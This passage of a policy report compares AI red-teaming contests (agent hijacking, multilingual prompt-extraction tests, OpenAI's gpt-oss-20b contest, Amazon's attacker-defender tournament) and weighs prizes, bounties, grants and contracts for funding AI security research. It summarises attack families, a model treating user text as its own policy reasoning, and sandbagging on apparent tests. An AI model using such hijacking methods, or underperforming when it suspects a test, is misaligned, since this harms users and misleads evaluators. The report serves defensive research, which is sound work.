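General ability did not explain these differences well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, yet 8.5% of attacks succeeded against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all the models, more capable ones resisted attacks slightly better, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the study could have missed a real but moderate relationship. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did resist attacks better. Dziemian and colleagues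 think the developer's training methods matter more than raw ability, and the 2025 paper had reached a similar view. CAISI, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that buyers can use such comparisons to choose a model. CAISI helped to design the analysis and was to receive the contest data.

Some attacks were much more useful than others. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and tried each on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, succeeded on Opus. A sponsor that pays the same for every success will get mostly the less useful attacks, because weak models are easier to break.

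Some of the 8,648 successful attacks would not count as findings if a finding has to be repeatable. When the researchers reran selected attacks on the same models, many failed. At least half worked again on the more resistant model families, Claude and GPT, but many of the original successes could still have been flukes.

A few people also did much of the most valuable work. The most widely effective group of attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios, came entirely from one entrant, and three other entrants each produced one of the next three groups. A contest with hundreds of entrants may partly be an expensive way to find a few highly skilled people, but it can still be worth the money if nobody knows beforehand who they are. Fredrikson told Kahn that the best performer on Gray Swan's original site was a lawyer from Melbourne.

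Gray Swan has since held the hijacking contest repeatedly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its site and opened its best-funded contest yet, with $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Entrants attack agents running in software that companies use, which is closer to real conditions than the simulated tools of 2025. Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, but as a co-sponsor it has an interest in that description. Neither its report nor Kahn's article gives results.

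Gray Swan also relaunched the site to address a shortage of testers. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, and Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The site's discussion channel has about 15,000 members, and he says that number would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep them interested. The new site offers beginners' challenges and certificates, and Gray Swan invites the best performers to do paid testing. A government running its own contest would compete for the same people.

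### Singapore's tests in less-resourced languages

Nearly all of this testing took place in English. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has held two contests to test models in other languages. The first, held with Humane Intelligence in November and December 2024, looked for cultural bias in four models: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's SEA-LION. IMDA invited 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and 308 other people took part online. Testers had to behave like ordinary users rather than attackers. A response counted if a trained annotator agreed that it was biased, and testers earned more points if they needed fewer prompts.

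IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) counts 1,335 accepted examples from the experts, 86% of which took only one prompt. It reports that 69.4% of the accepted examples were in regional languages and suggests that safeguards may be less effective outside English. The 69.4% share is weak evidence for this, because the experts also submitted more examples in those languages. Acceptance rates are a fairer comparison, at 67.2% in regional languages and 49.2% in English. But this gap may partly reflect differences in judging, because IMDA-affiliated staff scored the English responses and an annotator from each country scored the others. IMDA acknowledges that testers may also have been better at drawing out bias in their first language.

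The second contest, in January 2026, had a clearer test of success. More than 80 testers from 14 countries spent three hours trying to extract a hidden piece of text from seven simulated apps, first in English and then in a regional language. Annotators didn't have to judge whether a tester had succeeded, because the extracted text was proof. IMDA gave token prizes. The apps ran on two fairly small models, Google's Gemma 3 and a version of SEA-LION, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial models.

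IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attacks into four groups. The biggest difference between regional languages and English was in attacks that exploit how a model breaks text into tokens, which succeeded 52.5% of the time in regional languages and 21.6% in English. In a second group, the regional rate was about 11 percentage points higher, and in a third the two rates were nearly equal. Attacks that relied on social and cultural cues succeeded less often in regional languages (26.3%) than in English (37.6%). These results suggest that protection is weaker outside English for some kinds of attack, but not all.

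IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a tester who attacked the same app in English and Khmer. The English attack took more than an hour and 58 techniques, while a simple question in Khmer worked at once. The example involves only one person and one easy app. The full report also describes a case in which the same Khmer question failed once and then succeeded when only the hidden text had changed. A single trial is weak evidence in any language, whether it succeeds or fails.

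Weaknesses also differed between regional languages. Vietnamese testers solved their easy challenges within half an hour, then tried the same approach on apps in other languages, including Malay, with less success. A sponsor therefore cannot assume that results in one Asian language apply to others. It needs native speakers of each language it cares about, and few entrants to English-language contests will qualify.

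### OpenAI's contest for new weaknesses

OpenAI's contest limited each team to one entry instead of paying for volume. On 5 August 2025 the company released gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download and run, and offered $500,000 for weaknesses in it. It asked for vulnerabilities that nobody had yet identified, as Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*. Teams of up to five had 21 days to enter. A panel of experts from OpenAI and other laboratories would choose ten winners to receive $50,000 each, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025). The contest attracted more than 5,900 participants but just over 600 entries, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025).

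Entrants had a reason to explain a weakness, since they could not win just by submitting many examples of it. In *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, Durner singles out an entry by Charles Ye and Jasmine C. They measured activity inside the model and found that it could mistake a user's text for its own reasoning about policy. Durner adds that another OpenAI model, o4-mini, had the same weakness. Durner's own entry received an honourable mention for work on sandbagging, in which a model performs below its ability, in this case when a request looks like a test. Holistic AI, a software company among the ten winners, concluded that organisations need to govern whole agent systems rather than just models, and it sells a product for doing so.

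Even the entry that Durner singled out exploited a weakness that was partly known. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed this family of attacks among the common ones in the spring contest. Ye and Jasmine C. explained why these attacks work, which gives developers something specific to fix. In the hijacking contest a few months later, this family had the highest success rate of the 27 that Dziemian and colleagues distinguished. Either other developers had not yet learned of the explanation, or they had not managed to act on it.

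### Amazon's contest between attackers and defenders

Of these contests, only Amazon's Nova AI Challenge made repairing the model part of the competition. Amazon funded ten university teams. Five built automatic attackers, and five tried to protect a small coding model that Amazon had made for the contest. Three tournaments, the first in January 2025, came before the final. In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, or 5,000 in all. The defenders could train on the attacks from earlier rounds.

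*Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which an attack succeeded if the model wrote insecure code or helped with a cyberattack. An automatic scanner checked the code, and three security experts voted on each remaining conversation. Attackers lost points for repeating themselves, and defenders lost points if their model became less useful. Amazon multiplied each defending team's success rate by the fourth power of the share of usefulness its model had kept. In the first tournament, one team blocked 87.1% of attacks, but its model kept only 74.7% of its original usefulness, so the team's score fell to 27.1.

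Adding up the five defenders' results in each tournament gives a picture of their progress:

| Tournament | Conversations with insecure code | Conversations with help for a cyberattack | Average share of attacks blocked | Average score after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 967 | 587 | 68.8% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 1,378 | 237 | 67.3% | 59.9 |
| 3 | 1,039 | 178 | 73.2% | 69.4 |

The average share of attacks blocked dipped in the second tournament and ended only a little higher than it started, which does not fully support Sahai and colleagues' conclusion that the defenders became safer with each tournament. But the attackers were improving too, so the defenders had to improve to keep blocking a similar share. The last column shows a clearer gain. At first, teams often protected the model by making it refuse too much, but they had largely stopped by the third tournament.

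Help with cyberattacks fell by more than two-thirds, partly because attackers switched to insecure code, which was easier to obtain. The experts examined only conversations in which the scanner had found nothing, so the true number is higher in every round. Sahai and colleagues found that the defenders became resistant to attacks similar to those they had already seen, which is narrower than resistance to attacks in general. Despite these limits, this is the best evidence that a contest can lead to a safer model.

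### Comparing what the contests produced

The contests had such different aims that the number of successes is a poor way to compare them.

| Contest | Entrants | Models attacked | Prize money | What it mainly produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 8 | A graphics card | Examples of known failures |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 | 1, with a filter | $10,000, of which $7,400 paid | Corrections to the model's documentation |
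| ARIA pilot, 2024 | 457 | 3 | No sum published | A pool of proven testers |
| Singapore, 2024 | 362 | 4 | No sum published | Examples of bias in ten languages |
| Amazon Nova, 2025 | 10 teams | 5 versions of one model | Funding for every team | Better defences for a small model |
| Agent contest, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 22 | $171,800 | Many examples of known kinds, and a reusable test |
| gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | More than 5,900 | 1 | $500,000 | Explanations of weaknesses, some of them new |
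| Hijacking contest, 2025 | 464 | 13 | $40,000 | A ranking of models |
| Singapore, 2026 | More than 80 | 2 | Token prizes | Evidence that protection varies by language |

OpenAI's contest, which asked for weaknesses that nobody had yet identified, came closest to finding new kinds of weakness. Amazon's final and Singapore's first contest also gave credit for novel attacks, but only as one of several criteria. Singapore's contests mostly showed a known problem across more languages. IMDA notes that researchers had reported in 2023 that less common languages could weaken a model's safeguards. However, nobody had tested so many Asian languages side by side. Gray Swan's two contests mostly found more examples of known kinds of weakness. In the second, two of the three most successful strategies were forms of social engineering that earlier papers had discussed.

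More examples can still be useful to developers, who need many of them to train models to resist attacks, and to government institutes, which need them to test the next model. In the second contest, successful attacks kept arriving at a roughly constant rate until it closed, so a larger prize pool would probably have produced more attacks of the same kinds. A sponsor that wants different kinds of attacks has to reward variety, as Amazon did by marking down repeated attacks.

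Evidence that weaknesses were fixed is the rarest result of these contests. The Allen Institute changed a document, and Amazon's defenders improved a model that nobody outside the contest used. Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and gave the UK and US institutes the full set, but sharing attacks doesn't by itself fix the models.

The hijacking study contains a method that could fill this gap. Dziemian and colleagues replayed their selected attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. 16% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model was clearly harder to hijack, but the study gives no evidence that the contest led to the improvement. A sponsor could learn more by giving the developer only some of the attacks, then testing the developer's next model on both the shared and the withheld ones. If the model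 resisted only the attacks the developer had seen, the developer would have fixed those examples but not the underlying weakness.

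## Choosing between a prize, a bounty, a grant and a contract

The choice of instrument depends mainly on how well the sponsor can describe the result it wants and whether it can check that result. If the sponsor can do both but doesn't know how to achieve the result, a prize or a bounty fits. If nobody can describe the result beforehand, or the search costs more than researchers can afford to lose, a grant fits better. A contract suits work that the sponsor can already specify, such as running last year's jailbreaks against this year's model. Economic theory supports these rules fairly well, but economists have hardly tested them.

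### What the theory rests on

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) gave the first formal account of how to choose among patents, prizes and research contracts when researchers know more than the sponsor. Williams's review, *Innovation inducement prizes*, explains the main results. If both sides know an invention's cost and value, a prize or contract beats a patent, because a patent holder can charge prices that shut some users out. If researchers know more and the sponsor has to fix its terms in advance, a patent may do better, because firms will drop projects they know to be poor.

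Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, judge prizes better than patents when the sponsor knows the value of the result or defines it, as armed forces do when they order weapons. Patents matter little for AI weaknesses, because someone who finds a jailbreak can rarely patent it and sell it, but what the sponsor knows still matters. A government that decides which answers about nerve agents are dangerous can define the result it wants, but it is in a much worse position to do so for weaknesses it has not imagined.

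The difficulty of the problem matters most in choosing between a prize and a contract. According to Challenge Works (2026), which has run more than 100 prizes, Wright concluded that prizes are best for problems that are hard but not wildly speculative, and when capable researchers are scarce or unknown to the sponsor. Contracts and grants are best for predictable work that is likely to succeed. When research costs are uncertain, prizes also have an advantage over paying for the research directly, because researchers can judge their own costs and stay out if the prize seems too small to justify them.

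*Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) points out that all the competitors in Wright's model have the same idea, whereas in practice ideas are often scarce. A sponsor can post a prize for a need it already knows about, such as an attack that makes a shopping agent pay a stranger, but nobody could have posted a prize for indirect prompt injection before someone had thought of it. For such cases, the paper describes "blue-sky" prizes, which judges award to good work that nobody asked for. The judges have to put a value on each idea afterwards, and entrants have to trust them to do it fairly.

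That trust can be hard to earn. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) describes the best-known case, in which the British government offered £20,000 in 1714 for a way to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem in the 1750s, but a bitter dispute over the conditions delayed part of his payment until 1773. Entrants who expect such a dispute will value the prize at less than its stated amount.

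A prize with clear rules has a different weakness, because entrants neglect whatever the rules don't measure. Challenge Works describes a 2018 formal model by Galasso, Mitchell and Virag that shows this. By the same reasoning, a prize for successful attacks on an AI model will attract successful attacks, mostly without any explanation of why they work.

Sponsors can guard against this by tying some of the money to later use. Williams describes a group of US electric utilities that offered $30 million in 1992 for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical goal in 1993, but most of the payment depended on selling 250,000 units by 1997. Sales fell short, and Whirlpool never received the prize. A sponsor of AI security research could likewise hold back part of a reward until a developer uses the finding, but the finder's pay would then depend on a company that might prefer to do nothing.

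### Why grants can work without a guarantee

A grant looks like a poor bargain on paper, since the sponsor usually can't recover the money if nothing comes of the work. Maurer and Scotchmer explain why researchers do the work anyway: a sponsor can refuse the next grant to anyone who wasted the last one. In their model, a researcher does the work as long as

c ≤ (λ / r) × (ρ − c)

where c is the cost of the project, ρ is the size of the grant, λ is the number of fundable ideas the researcher has each year, and r is the annual rate at which the researcher discounts future income. The left side is what the researcher saves by doing nothing. The right side is the value of all the future grants that this would forfeit.

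Suppose a project costs £60,000, the grant is £80,000 and the discount rate is 10%. The condition holds for anyone who expects at least 0.3 fundable ideas a year, or about one every three years. People with fewer ideas would gain more by pocketing the money, but they could do this only once. The grant system therefore selects productive researchers even though the sponsor cannot measure productivity directly.

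This only works if the programme continues. A sponsor that plans a single round of AI security grants has no future money to withhold, so it needs another control, such as paying in stages. In the simple version of the model, a competent researcher who does the work will also always succeed. Maurer and Scotchmer accept that if honest researchers can fail too, the sponsor needs to look at their whole record. Honest searches for unknown weaknesses will often fail, and a sponsor that cut off everyone who found nothing would soon be funding only projects that were likely to succeed.

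### Contracts as a reward

In this literature, "contract" can also mean the follow-on contract that a sponsor awards to put an idea into practice, as in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2021). In that paper's model, the sponsor doesn't know how hard the inventor works or what it would cost each firm to carry out the idea, though each firm knows its own costs.

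If the sponsor knew those costs, it could pay the inventor a cash prize and give the work to the cheapest firm. Since it doesn't, the firm that wins the contract will earn some profit from its private knowledge. The sponsor has to give up that profit anyway, so it can use the contract to reward the inventor. It should favour the inventor for the contract when the idea is valuable and handicap the inventor when it isn't. It should add cash only when the idea is so valuable that the contract is too small a reward.

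An earlier draft, Che, Iossa and Rey (2017), gives examples of governments doing roughly this. Chile gave firms that had proposed airport projects a bidding advantage of 20 percentage points for two proposals and 10 for a third. According to the draft, the approach is wrong when some firms are good at inventing and others at carrying out the work. In that case, the sponsor should separate the two jobs and pay the inventor in cash.

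Someone who finds a weakness in an AI model, such as a jailbreak, usually cannot win a contract to repair it, because only the developer can retrain the model. Cash is therefore the natural reward. But a team that builds a tool for detecting backdoors may also be the best team to run it. The prospect of a paid contract to inspect the models a government buys might motivate that team for less money than a large prize would.

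### A team decides whether to enter

Suppose a team would have to spend £60,000 on a search for a 1-in-20 chance of winning £1 million. Its expected winnings are £50,000, so it would lose £10,000 on average and doesn't enter, even though the prize is almost 17 times its costs. To break even on average, it would need a prize of 20 times its costs, or £1.2 million. Maurer and Scotchmer make the same point about medicines. By the drug industry's own estimate, fewer than one development effort in five succeeds, so the reward for a success has to be at least five times the average cost of an effort.

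Suppose instead that the sponsor pays £20,000 for each valid finding and the team expects to make four. The team expects to earn £80,000, which is £20,000 more than its costs, so it enters. The bounty is also much safer for the team. If findings turn up independently at an average of four per search, the team has about a 76% chance of making the three it needs to cover its costs, compared with a 5% chance of covering them under the prize.

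If the team expects other researchers to report two of its four findings first, these duplicates cut its expected payment to £40,000 and it stays out again. In Hack the Pentagon, about one report in nine described a valid flaw that nobody had already reported, so a researcher who expects every report to earn money is being very optimistic.

A grant reduces what the team stands to lose. A £10,000 grant towards costs is enough to make the £1 million prize break even, and £30,000 makes it as attractive on average as the bounties.

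| Offer | Team's expected receipts | Expected gain after £60,000 of costs | Sponsor's loss if the team finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 million prize | £50,000 | −£10,000, so the team stays out | None |
| £1.2 million prize | £60,000 | £0 | None |
| £1 million prize and £10,000 grant | £60,000 | £0 | £10,000 |
| £1 million prize and £30,000 grant | £80,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 |
| £60,000 grant, no prize | £60,000 | £0 | £60,000 |
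| £20,000 per finding, four expected | £80,000 | £20,000 | None |

In all three break-even rows, the sponsor expects to spend the same £60,000 on the team, because somebody has to cover the cost of the search. But who can take part depends on who bears the loss when a search fails. A large company can accept a 5% chance of winning £1.2 million, which covers its costs on average. Three researchers with little in the bank would need a much larger prize to take the same risk, so it is cheaper to attract them by paying in advance.

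Grants have two drawbacks not shown in the table. The sponsor has to pick recipients before it sees any results, and it will pay some teams that would have entered anyway. A team with odds of 1 in 10 already expected £100,000 from the original prize, so a grant to that team buys nothing extra. Combining grants and prizes is still often sensible. DARPA did so in AIxCC, and Gallini and Scotchmer reach a similar answer in theory. A sponsor that knows the value of a result but not which firm is most efficient should offer both fixed fees and prizes, because it has to select the right firm and get it to work hard enough.

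Whether teams enter also depends on why the odds are long. If the problem is so hard that any team has only a 1-in-20 chance, nobody enters. But if someone is sure to win and the odds are long only because 20 equal teams are competing, a few will drop out. With 16 teams left, each can expect to win £62,500 on average and spends £60,000, so together they spend £960,000 to produce one winning result. Wright counted this among the main drawbacks of competing for a reward, since rivals repeat each other's work and keep their intermediate findings secret.

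Each additional approach raises the chance of success by less than the one before. Maurer and Scotchmer calculate that if n independent approaches each fail with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − pⁿ. When each approach has a 60% chance of failing, three give a 78% chance of success and six give 95%, so the second three add only 17 points. They add even less if the teams all try the same thing. Where the plausible approaches are already known, a sponsor can assign a different one to each grantee or contractor, whereas a prize leaves entrants to crowd into whichever looks best.

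Having many teams compete is probably less wasteful when they are searching for AI weaknesses than when they are racing to build one machine. Sixteen teams attacking the same model may find sixteen different weaknesses, and a bounty can pay for all of them.

These sums count only cash. Challenge Works reports that teams pursuing the Ansari X Prize, for private spaceflight, invested more than $100 million to win $10 million. They must have expected something else, such as prestige, investors or later contracts. A well-known prize might therefore attract the £60,000 team despite the £10,000 shortfall. Supporters of prizes call the ten-to-one ratio leverage, and it is a good deal for the sponsor. But the ratio doesn't show how much of the $100 million the teams would have spent on spacecraft anyway, and some of the money may have gone to the kind of duplicated work that worried Wright.

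### The evidence on prizes

The best evidence that prizes cause invention comes from Victorian farm machinery. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held competitions at its annual shows, and Brunt and colleagues collected the records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from 1839 to 1939. The society announced each year's prizes a year in advance, and its engineers tested the machines, in some cases on working farms. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries worked well enough. They awarded it the next year to an improved machine from the American maker Cyrus McCormick.

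The society may have offered prizes in fields where inventors were already busy, so a simple comparison of prizes and patents would mislead. Brunt and colleagues avoided this problem by using the society's prize schedule from 1856 to 1872, when prizes rotated on a fixed three-year cycle from tools for tillage and drainage to machines for growing and harvesting crops, and then to machines for preparing crops and cattle feed. Inventions are unlikely to have followed the same cycle by coincidence, so a rise in patents in a field's prize year was probably due to the prize.

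Brunt and colleagues found a modest rise in patents. During the rotation, each additional medal on offer was associated with 8% more patents in its field, and each additional gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money was associated with an increase of less than 1%. Among patents valuable enough for their owners to pay a £50 renewal fee, the increases were 18% for a medal and 23% for a gold medal. They found no significant sign that inventors had merely moved from one kind of machine to another.

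These results need some caution because prizes had no statistically detectable effect on patents over the full century. Several of the medal effects also weakened when the researchers controlled for the cash offered at the same time, and the gold medal estimates are based on only 16 medals announced in the years the data cover. A gold medal was also associated with 36% more renewed patents among inventors who never entered the competitions. Brunt and colleagues suggest that inventors learned from the prize list which problems were worth solving. If so, a government might get part of the benefit just by publishing a credible list of the AI weaknesses it most wants people to investigate.

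The economic historian Zorina Khan studied another British institution and reached a less favourable view of prizes. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand awards made by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, matched with patent records and biographies of the applicants. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors with something valuable to sell usually patented it and ignored the prize. This left the society to choose among the rest.

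The two studies can be reconciled. The agricultural society let inventors enter machines they had already patented, so good inventors didn't have to give up anything to compete. A public bounty on AI models should follow that example. If it barred findings that a researcher had also sent to the developer's own bounty, or stopped researchers from publishing after a fix, the best researchers might take their work elsewhere. The drawback of the more generous rule is that the public will sometimes pay for a finding the developer would have bought.

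There is less evidence on large modern prizes. In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) examined the Progressive Automotive X Prize, which offered $10 million for a highly efficient car. They compared its objectives, design and performance with what one would expect from theory. A close study of one prize can show how the rules worked in practice, but not what carmakers and inventors would have done without the prize.

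None of this research compares a prize with a grant or a contract for the same problem, which is what a sponsor needs to know. After Congress gave all US agencies the power to offer prizes, Williams found "a very small evidence base" and urged agencies to run field experiments. *Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory*, which revisits the automotive prize, argues that neither the economists nor the policy writers behind that law had given a satisfying justification for prizes.

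Work up to 2026 has not changed this much. In its July review, Challenge Works still describes the evidence on cause and additionality as emerging, and says that only a few studies convincingly compare results with what would have happened otherwise. Challenge Works earns its income from prizes, so it had good reason to report stronger evidence if it had found any. It also reports broad agreement that prizes work best alongside other funding, under particular conditions. That is sensible, but too general to settle the choice between a £1 million prize and twenty £50,000 grants. A sponsor with a dozen similar problems could improve the evidence by randomly assigning some to bounties and the rest to grants, then comparing the results.

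### Matching the instrument to the weakness

With so little direct evidence, the match between weaknesses and instruments has to rest mostly on theory and on what past programmes produced.

Repeatable rule-breaking is the easiest case because the sponsor can state the rule, a judge can rerun the attack, and many people can afford to try. A bounty pays for each result and keeps running as models change. A contest is better when the sponsor wants to compare several models at one point in time, as in the 2025 hijacking contest. Once an attack is known, the sponsor has no reason to offer a prize for repeating it and can instead hire a supplier to run it against each new version.

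Finding hidden backdoors takes two instruments, a contest for building detectors and a contract for inspecting real models. A contest works well for detectors because organisers can plant backdoors and score each detector on how many it finds. It works badly for inspecting a real model, which may have no backdoor to find. Suppose a team thinks there is a 1-in-100 chance that a model contains a backdoor, and that it would find one half the time. The prize would have to be £12 million for the team to expect to cover £60,000 of costs. If nobody claimed it, the sponsor wouldn't know whether the model was clean or nobody had looked. A contract pays for the search whether or not it finds anything, and a careful search that finds nothing is still useful to a government about to buy the model.

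Some failures appear only after long use. An agent might follow its instructions for a day but drift from them over a month, or a companion chatbot might slowly come to encourage a user's delusions. Finding these failures takes months of testing or access to records of real use, and a researcher working for a possible bounty would have to fund that work themselves. The developer might also replace the model before the study ended. A grant removes most of the risk to the researcher. Once the study has produced a reliable test, a sponsor can specify routine monitoring in a contract.

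Weaknesses that nobody has yet described are the hardest to buy, because the sponsor can't specify the goal. Small exploratory grants are a reasonable start. Maurer and Scotchmer describe how NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts, which had about $4 million a year, gave up to $75,000 to explore an idea for space propulsion and up to $500,000 to test the promising ones. The results were mixed. NASA took up one idea for further development, while critics said that another relied on pseudoscience. A sponsor of AI research like this should also expect some embarrassments. It can add a blue-sky prize for the best new explanation, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-20b. The prize would also reach people who would never apply for a grant.

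| Kind of weakness | First choice | Main reason | When to use something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable rule-breaking | Bounty | The sponsor can define and check each finding, and entrants can search cheaply | A contest to compare models; a contract to rerun known attacks |
| Hidden backdoors | A contest for detection tools; a contract for inspecting real models | Planted flaws give the contest a fair score, while a real model may contain nothing to find | Grants, if no detection method is yet good enough to test |
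| Failures that appear only in long use | Grant | The work is slow and costly, and entrants could not carry the loss | A contract for monitoring, once a reliable test exists |
| Weaknesses nobody has yet described | Small grants, with larger ones for promising results | The sponsor cannot state the goal in advance | A blue-sky prize, if it has judges whom entrants trust |

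## Writing the problem statement

A problem statement defines what a programme will pay for. If it is vague, judges cannot tell which findings are valid, and if it is too narrow, entrants have no reason to report flaws its author did not anticipate. The best compromise is probably to offer most of the money under a precise statement and the rest through a separate open category, although the strongest evidence for open calls comes from military research awards rather than from AI.

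### The parts of a statement

A problem statement should first identify the target system by listing the model version, the filters and their settings, the instructions the model receives and any tools it can use. A product name is not enough, because the company can change the model, its safety filter or its hidden instructions at any time. At DEF CON in 2024, an unexpected filter setting made some attacks easier. The sponsor also has to keep the listed set-up available until judging ends, or nobody can rerun a disputed finding.

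The attacker's assumed access covers what entrants may use or change and what they may know. An ordinary user can type to a chatbot, but a criminal trying to hijack someone else's agent may only be able to send it an email. A dishonest supplier can alter the training data. Making an agent leak a file would be easy for the supplier, so it is more impressive when an entrant does it by email alone. Generous access, such as letting entrants read the agent's instructions, helps them find flaws faster but makes their success rate a poorer guide to the danger in ordinary use.

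The problem statement should define failure as an event that two strangers would both recognise, such as "the agent pays an invoice that the user did not approve", which organisers can check in the payment log. "Harmful output" is too vague, since even Franco's five AI judges disagreed widely about it. If the real failure would be dangerous to demonstrate, organisers can hide a harmless piece of text in the system and ask entrants to extract it, as Singapore did in 2026.

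The statement also needs to specify the success rate an attack must reach, because one success proves very little. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. If the sponsor reruns each attack ten times and requires five successes, an attack that works 30% of the time would still pass about 15% of the time. With 20 reruns and ten required successes, the same attack would pass only 5% of the time, while an attack that works 70% of the time would pass 98% of the time.

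However, a fixed rate could exclude an attack that works only once in 100 tries, which may be serious if the attacker can send thousands of emails for free. For attacks like this, the sponsor could set a maximum number of attempts and require a success within that limit in several separate trials.

Entrants need to be able to check whether a finding counts as new. It is unfair to require that a finding be new to the developer, because entrants can't know what the developer has found in private. A better baseline is a dated public list of known methods, plus the programme's own published findings. A sponsor that wants many examples of a known attack should not require novelty.

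Severity depends on how much harm a failure could do, how many people it could affect, and whether anyone could undo the harm. The problem statement can define each severity level by an outcome, so that leaking one colleague's diary ranks below leaking every patient's medical record.

Finally, the statement has to say what is out of scope. Such lists often mix forbidden acts, such as attacking real customers, with findings the programme will not pay for. It is better to list these separately, because a researcher who finds an unpaid flaw without breaking any rule should still have somewhere to report it.

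### Flaws outside the terms

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), an industry consortium that wanted to prevent music piracy, invited the public to attack six technologies. Four of them were watermarks, which are faint signals in a recording that a music player can detect. *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, McGregor and colleagues) reports that entrants received no documentation and no direct access to the software that embedded or detected the watermarks. A real pirate would probably have had more access, since anyone could have bought a player containing the detector and taken it apart.

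To qualify for the cash prize, successful entrants also had to keep their results secret, according to Slashdot. The team, which included the Princeton professor Edward Felten, turned down the money and planned to present a paper. The consortium's lawyer then threatened legal action under US copyright law and wrote that disclosing anything learned from the challenge would be "outside the scope of activities permitted by the Agreement", according to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*. The team withdrew the paper in April 2001 and presented it later that year at the USENIX Security Symposium, as IT World Canada reported. If the researchers had accepted the prize, the public would have learned much less about how weak the watermarks were.

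Swiss Post's public test of its e-voting system, in February and March 2019, missed a critical flaw for a different reason. Swiss Post invited participants to attack the system from outside. Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, who worked outside the test's terms, found the flaw in the vote shuffle by studying the source code. The shuffle was meant to hide who had cast each vote, and a mathematical proof was meant to show that no vote had changed during the shuffle. The flaw allowed whoever ran the shuffle to alter votes and still produce a proof that passed.

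Swiss Post replied that an attacker would first need control of its servers. That was true, but the proof was meant to protect voters from such an attacker. Researchers then reported more critical flaws, including one that affected the version some cantons were already using, and Swiss Post withdrew its system from the May 2019 votes.

The same gap could easily occur in a programme on AI. If its problem statement assumes that the attacker is a user typing to a chatbot, nobody will earn anything by finding a backdoor that a data supplier planted. A sponsor may have good reasons not to pay for every kind of attack, but it should still accept reports from people who never registered and reports about attackers it did not have in mind.

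### What an unbroken target proves

*The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (Schneier, 1998) argues that an unclaimed prize for breaking a product proves very little about the product's security, although companies sometimes offer such prizes and cite them as proof. Contest organizers often withhold information that a real attacker would have. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published a coded message and offered a prize for reading it. Nobody won, but cryptographers who studied the cipher itself later broke it repeatedly.

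The sponsor also doesn't know how hard anyone tried. Ten people who each spend 100 hours may all try the same things, and they may not be competent. Prizes are rarely large enough to attract competent people. In 1998, Schneier considered $125 an hour a conservative rate. At that rate, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks' work, and only the winner receives it. He compares such contests to offering $10,000 to the first person who steals a book from his house. If nobody does, it may be because no burglar heard about the offer.

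DARPA's FETT bounty on secure processors partly answers this argument, because DARPA could show how many hours researchers had spent on the attack. Showing that they tried different methods is harder. A sponsor that wants to learn from failed attacks should ask entrants to log their time and methods, and might pay a small sum for a good log even when the attack fails. Schneier's caution also applies to tests by experts, since FAR.AI's testers did not break Claude Fable 5 but some of Franco's attacks did.

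Schneier does think some contests are fair. He and his colleagues published the full design of their cipher, Twofish, and offered $10,000 for the best criticism of it. They did not define in advance what a winning attack had to achieve. Somebody would win even if nobody broke the cipher, so researchers could expect a partial result to count. Few AI companies publish their leading models in full, but a sponsor can still offer a prize for the best analysis.

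### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize combined a broad question with strict tests. In 2022 it offered $250,000 for finding "an important task where larger language models do worse" (NYU, *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize*). Larger models usually do better, so an exception might reveal a fault in how developers train them. One winning task asked models to write a famous saying with a different last word. Larger models were more likely to end it with the usual word instead.

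*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers judged entries. Each entry needed at least 300 examples, an argument for why the task mattered and a plot of results on public GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that entrants could not tune their examples to the models used for judging. They also paid people to check the answers, because anyone could produce the desired trend by labelling wrong answers as right. On every winning task, the checkers agreed with at least 98% of the labels.

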